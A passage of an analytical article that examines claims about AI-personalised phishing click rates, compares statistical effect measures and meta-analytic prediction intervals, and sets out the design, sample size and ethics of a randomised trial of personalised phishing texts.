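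In an April 2026 article, Microsoft presented the figures as current observations, writing "we are seeing" click rates reach 54% when attackers use AI. It called the rise from 12% a 450% increase, but the correct figure is 350%, as the preprint states. The article's only footnote cites the 2025 report and follows a passage about where attacks occur. Microsoft could have separate data from real attacks, but such data would be unlikely to produce the same two percentages.

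Microsoft attributes the higher click rate to AI's ability to adapt messages to their targets. The volunteer experiment only weakly supports this explanation, because a single email that human experts wrote for a whole group also had a 54% click rate.

All of these statements are about email. Using them to warn people about texts would mean assuming that neither the channel nor the choice of volunteers affects click rates. Multiplying the 18% click rate for generic texts in the live experiment by 4.5 gives 81%, far more than the share of volunteers who clicked on the personalised emails.

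## Calculating a forecast and its uncertainty

Multiplying 18% by 4.5 assumes that the relative risk stays the same at every base rate. Other assumptions produce very different forecasts from the same data. The table applies the result of Jagatic and colleagues (16% for a stranger, 72% for a friend) to a generic text that 2% of people click, treating logins as clicks for simplicity.

| Measure held constant | Value at Indiana University | Calculation | Forecast |
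|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 72 / 16 = 4.5 | 2% × 4.5 | 9% |
| Odds ratio | (72/28) / (16/84) = 13.5 | Odds of 2/98 × 13.5 = 0.276 | 22% |
| Percentage-point difference | 72 − 16 = 56 | 2% + 56 points | 58% |
| Survival ratio | 28 / 84 = 1/3 | 98% × 1/3 = 33% do not click | 67% |

The survival ratio, a term from medicine, compares the people who don't respond instead of those who do. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) includes it among the measures it compares.

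### Why no measure has to stay constant

Which measure stays constant depends on why the base rate differs. Suppose 4% of people click on a generic message in one setting and 8% on a personalised one. The base rate could change in several ways:

| Setting | Generic | Personalised | Relative risk | Odds ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 8% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4 points |
| Half of the recipients never notice messages | 2% | 4% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 points |
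| The generic story suits half as many people | 2% | 8% | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6 points |
| Another 6% click on anything out of curiosity | 10% | 14% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4 points |

The relative risk stays the same only if people fail to notice messages, and the risk difference stays the same only if more people are curious. When the generic story suits fewer people, every measure changes.

Colnet and colleagues give a medical example in which the relative risk stayed constant. A treatment for high blood pressure reduced the risk of a stroke to 0.6 times its previous level, both in patients with a 1.5% risk and in patients with a 20% risk. The risk fell by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and by 8 in the second. With another treatment, the relative risk might differ between groups.

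They use Russian roulette to show when the survival ratio would stay constant. One round kills one player in six, so it multiplies everyone's chance of survival by 5/6, however likely they were to die of something else. Using a friend's name would also have a constant effect if, on every list, it persuaded two-thirds of the people who would have ignored a stranger to click. That is hard to believe for a list where 98% ignore the generic text, since many of them probably never read it.

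Another problem with the odds ratio is that it can change when groups are combined, even if it is the same in each group. Suppose personalisation has an odds ratio of 3 among cautious people, whose click rate rises from 5% to 13.6%, and among careless people, whose rate rises from 50% to 75%. If the two groups are equally large, the overall rate rises from 27.5% to 44.3%, an odds ratio of only 2.1.

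For texts, the relative risk is the most reasonable choice at low base rates, because unread messages and a general reluctance to open links probably reduce clicks on generic and personalised texts by similar factors. The relative risk fails at high base rates, so forecasters should not apply a large ratio measured at a low base rate to a high one.

### The forecast table

The next table multiplies three base click rates by four relative risks. The 2% rate is the median for the simulated phone attacks that Verizon reported. The 5% rate is close to the rate for generic emails among Braunschweig employees with public profiles, and the 15% rate is a little below the rate for generic texts in the live experiment with volunteers.

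| Relative risk | Source | What varied | Base 2% | Base 5% | Base 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Sommestad and Karlzén | How far emails were adapted, often through the sender or greeting | 3% | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| 1.8 | Czybik and colleagues, people with profiles only | Personalisation by a model, and the pretext | 3.6% | 9% | 27% |
| 2.6 | Czybik and colleagues, everyone | Personalisation by a model, the pretext and the kind of recipient | 5.2% | 13% | 39% |
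| 4.5 | Jagatic and colleagues | A friend or a stranger as the apparent sender | 9% | 22.5% | 67.5% |

The 1.8 figure is the best starting point for a forecast when a language model tailors messages to people whose details it can find. The 4.5 figure applies only to texts that convincingly imitate a friend.

The forecast depends more on the base rate than on the ratio. Raising the base rate from 2% to 15% multiplies the forecast by 7.5, while raising the ratio from 1.5 to 4.5 multiplies it by 3. With a ratio of 1.8, personalisation would add 16 clicks per 1,000 delivered texts at a base rate of 2% and 120 at a base rate of 15%.

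These forecasts apply only to people whose details the sender has right. The ratio for the whole list of Italian WhatsApp numbers is 1.3, which lowers the forecast at a base rate of 5% from 9% to 6.5%.

Chance alone makes each forecast uncertain. For example, the 18% click rate in the live experiment by Rahman and colleagues and the 1.8 from Braunschweig together give a forecast of 32%. On the logarithmic scale, the squared standard errors of the two estimates add up:

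√(0.155² + 0.179²) ≈ 0.237

This gives a 95% interval from 20% to 51%. The interval assumes that the Braunschweig ratio applies to texts and to those volunteers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### The average effect and the next effect

A confidence interval for an average shows how precisely researchers know the average, not how much the effect varies between settings. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* says people often miss this distinction. For example, Sommestad and Karlzén's interval of 1.1 to 2.0 does not mean that 95% of campaigns would have a relative risk in that range.

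A prediction interval describes the range in which the true effect in a new setting should fall. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a simple formula for it:

average ± t × √(SE² + τ²)

For relative risks, the calculation uses logarithms. SE is the standard error of the average, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings. The multiplier t is 12.7 for three experiments and 3.2 for five. More experiments reduce SE, but they don't reduce τ if the true effects differ.

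Five email experiments compared personalised messages with less personalised ones and provide enough data for an example:

| Experiment | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Personalised opening, employees | 1.5 (1.1–2.1) |
| First name, university and consultancy | 0.95 (0.55–1.65) |
| Personalised by a model, Braunschweig employees with profiles | 1.8 (1.2–2.5) |
| Personalised by a model, university volunteers | 4.7 (1.5–14) |
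| Personalised by a model, Milan students | 7.7 (1.0–58) |

With the standard moment estimate of τ (0.31 on the logarithmic scale), the average relative risk is 1.7, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 2.5 and a prediction interval of 0.5 to 5.5. At a base rate of 5%, the average corresponds to a click rate of about 8%, with a prediction interval of about 3% to 28%. Personalisation probably raises the click rate on average, but in the next experiment it could halve the rate or multiply it by five.

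This pattern is common in medicine. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) cites a review of meta-analyses whose confidence intervals excluded a zero effect. In about 70% of them, the prediction interval still included zero or an effect in the opposite direction.

Even the range from 0.5 to 5.5 is probably too narrow. The formula treats τ as known, but five experiments are too few to estimate precisely how much effects vary. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) tested conventional intervals on simulated data and found that they missed the new effect too often, especially with few studies. The paper's alternative method draws a plausible τ, then a plausible average, and then a new effect. It repeats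 this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the results. Its intervals were usually wider than the conventional ones.

When only the three experiments with model-written messages are used, the average relative risk is 2.9, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.0, but the prediction interval runs from 0.0003 to about 29,000. No real campaign could have a ratio of 29,000. The prediction interval is this wide because three experiments are too few to estimate the variation between settings. A better formula would not solve this, since Kronthaler and Held's method typically reached the intended accuracy only with more than three studies.

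The experiments also differ from each other. Some measured clicks and others measured whether people gave away information, and their generic messages ranged from adapted spam to convincing administrative requests. According to Higgins and colleagues, a prediction applies only to a new study that is sufficiently similar to the old ones. They call the effects in such studies exchangeable, meaning that nobody could say beforehand which would be larger. All five experiments used email, and there are reasons to expect texts to differ. The interval from 0.5 to 5.5 is therefore a rough prediction for another email experiment, and it may not contain the effect in texts.

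### Which differences a forecaster must measure

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed formal rules for "transporting" a causal result from one setting to another. The forecaster draws a diagram of what influences the outcome and marks every part that may differ between the settings. The forecaster can ignore differences that don't affect clicks. If the mix of recipients differs and affects how people respond, the forecaster needs to measure each group's response in the old setting and its share of recipients in the new one.

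If the groups respond in the same way in both settings, the forecast is

new click rate = sum over groups of (click rate of the group in the experiment × share of the group in the new setting)

Suppose an experiment finds the following rates:

| Group | Generic | Personalised | Share of experiment | Share of new list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 6% | 12% | 80% | 30% |
| Retired people | 10% | 11% | 20% | 70% |

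In the experiment, the overall click rates are 6.8% and 11.8%, a relative risk of 1.7. On the new list they are 8.8% and 11.3%, so the relative risk falls to 1.3, even though people in each group behave the same as before. Averaging the groups' relative risks of 2.0 and 1.1 by their shares of the list would give 1.4, which is slightly too high. Colnet and colleagues show that the correct weights are each group's share of the clicks on the generic message.

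They also show that the choice of measure affects how much a forecaster needs to know. To carry over a percentage-point difference, a forecaster needs data only on the characteristics that change the effect and differ between the populations. To carry over a relative risk, the forecaster generally also needs data on characteristics that change only the base rate, unless the ratio is the same in every group. However, because click rates must stay between 0% and 100%, a constant percentage-point difference is possible only at some base rates.

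To apply the Braunschweig result to email at another university, a forecaster would need to know at least the share of employees with public information about them, the kinds of jobs they do and their experience of phishing training. Without demographic data on the Braunschweig employees, even this forecast would be partly guesswork.

Applying the email result to texts is harder. None of the Braunschweig employees received a text, so weighting the groups differently cannot show how any of them would respond to one. The email result would be enough only if the channel affected clicks solely through something researchers could measure in both settings, such as how often people notice a message. If people also react differently to a stranger's knowledge of their job when it appears in a text, the forecaster needs data from texts.

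### A trial that would answer the question

The most direct trial would randomly assign phone users to one of four groups:

| | Generic text | Personalised text |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | Group A | Group B |
| Written by a language model | Group C | Group D |

Comparing C with D would show how much personalisation by a model adds, and comparing A with B would show how much personalisation by a person adds. Researchers should enrol only people whose details they have, so that all four groups contain the same kind of people. They should use the same pretexts in every group, preferably several, since one unusual pretext could determine the result. Letting the model choose a different pretext for each person would require a fifth group.

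The trial has to be large enough to distinguish the expected click rates. For two groups of equal size, the number of delivered messages needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives

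7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 430

For 5% and 7.5%, it gives about 1,470, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample if the rates stay similar. The base rate also matters:

| Base rate | Relative risk 1.5 | Relative risk 1.8 | Relative risk 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,820 | 1,660 | 1,140 |
| 5% | 1,470 | 630 | 430 |
| 15% | 420 | 180 | 120 |

Four groups of 1,470 would require 5,880 delivered texts. Testing whether a model's personalisation works better than a person's would require about 5,600 texts per group if the person's raised the click rate from 5% to 7.5% and the model's raised it from 5% to 10%.

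A sample large enough to detect an effect can also be too small to measure it precisely. If 430 people in each group received a text and the click rates were 5% and 10%, the 95% interval for the relative risk would still run from 1.2 to 3.3. Researchers in this field have rarely calculated sample sizes in advance. Only three of the 48 papers that Sommestad and Karlzén reviewed explicitly used a power analysis to choose their sample size.

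Researchers should record every text they try to send and whether it is filtered, delivered or clicked. If about half of the attempts succeeded, as in the live experiment, delivering 1,470 texts per group would take nearly 3,000 attempts. Checking each number with an ordinary confirmation text at sign-up would prevent most of these failures. Leaving the phone networks' filters in place would show whether they block generic texts more often than personalised ones.

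### Consent and harm

Telling people exactly what to expect would ruin the measurement, but experimenting on them without asking can cause distress. After the 2005 experiment, only seven of the 1,731 participants asked to be excluded, but others were angry. According to Jagatic and colleagues, some people whose names appeared as senders thought they had a computer virus, and may have changed their passwords needlessly. The experiment took place near the end of the semester, when students were already under stress. If participants in the new trial complained at the same rate as in 2005 (1.7%), 5,880 texts would lead to about 100 complaints.

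Employees at Braunschweig could neither consent nor withdraw. The phishing training was mandatory, and the staff council required anonymous results to protect employees from punishment. Removing one person's data would have meant recording who had clicked. Czybik and colleagues describe this as a compromise for their setting, not a model for other studies.

The text-message experiment by Rahman and colleagues is a better starting point because participants consented to a study, though they did not know its real purpose. An ethics board approved the deception, the researchers sent each person at most two messages, and the university's IT department was ready to reassure people who called.

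A trial with personalised texts needs further safeguards, because participants may worry about how a stranger learned where they work. Researchers could ask for a job title and other harmless details at sign-up, get permission to use them in later messages, and delete them afterwards. They should not impersonate real friends or colleagues, threaten people with arrest or debt, or collect passwords. Participants who click should see an explanation immediately, and the rest should receive one when the trial ends. An independent board should be able to stop the trial if complaints exceed a limit set in advance.

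These protections would make the trial less like a real campaign. Volunteers who recently gave researchers their job title may not be surprised to see it in a text. Waiting several months before sending the message and asking about many unrelated topics at sign-up would both reduce this problem. The details volunteers provide would also be more accurate than those a model finds on the web, so the trial would probably overestimate the effect for a sender who has to search for them.
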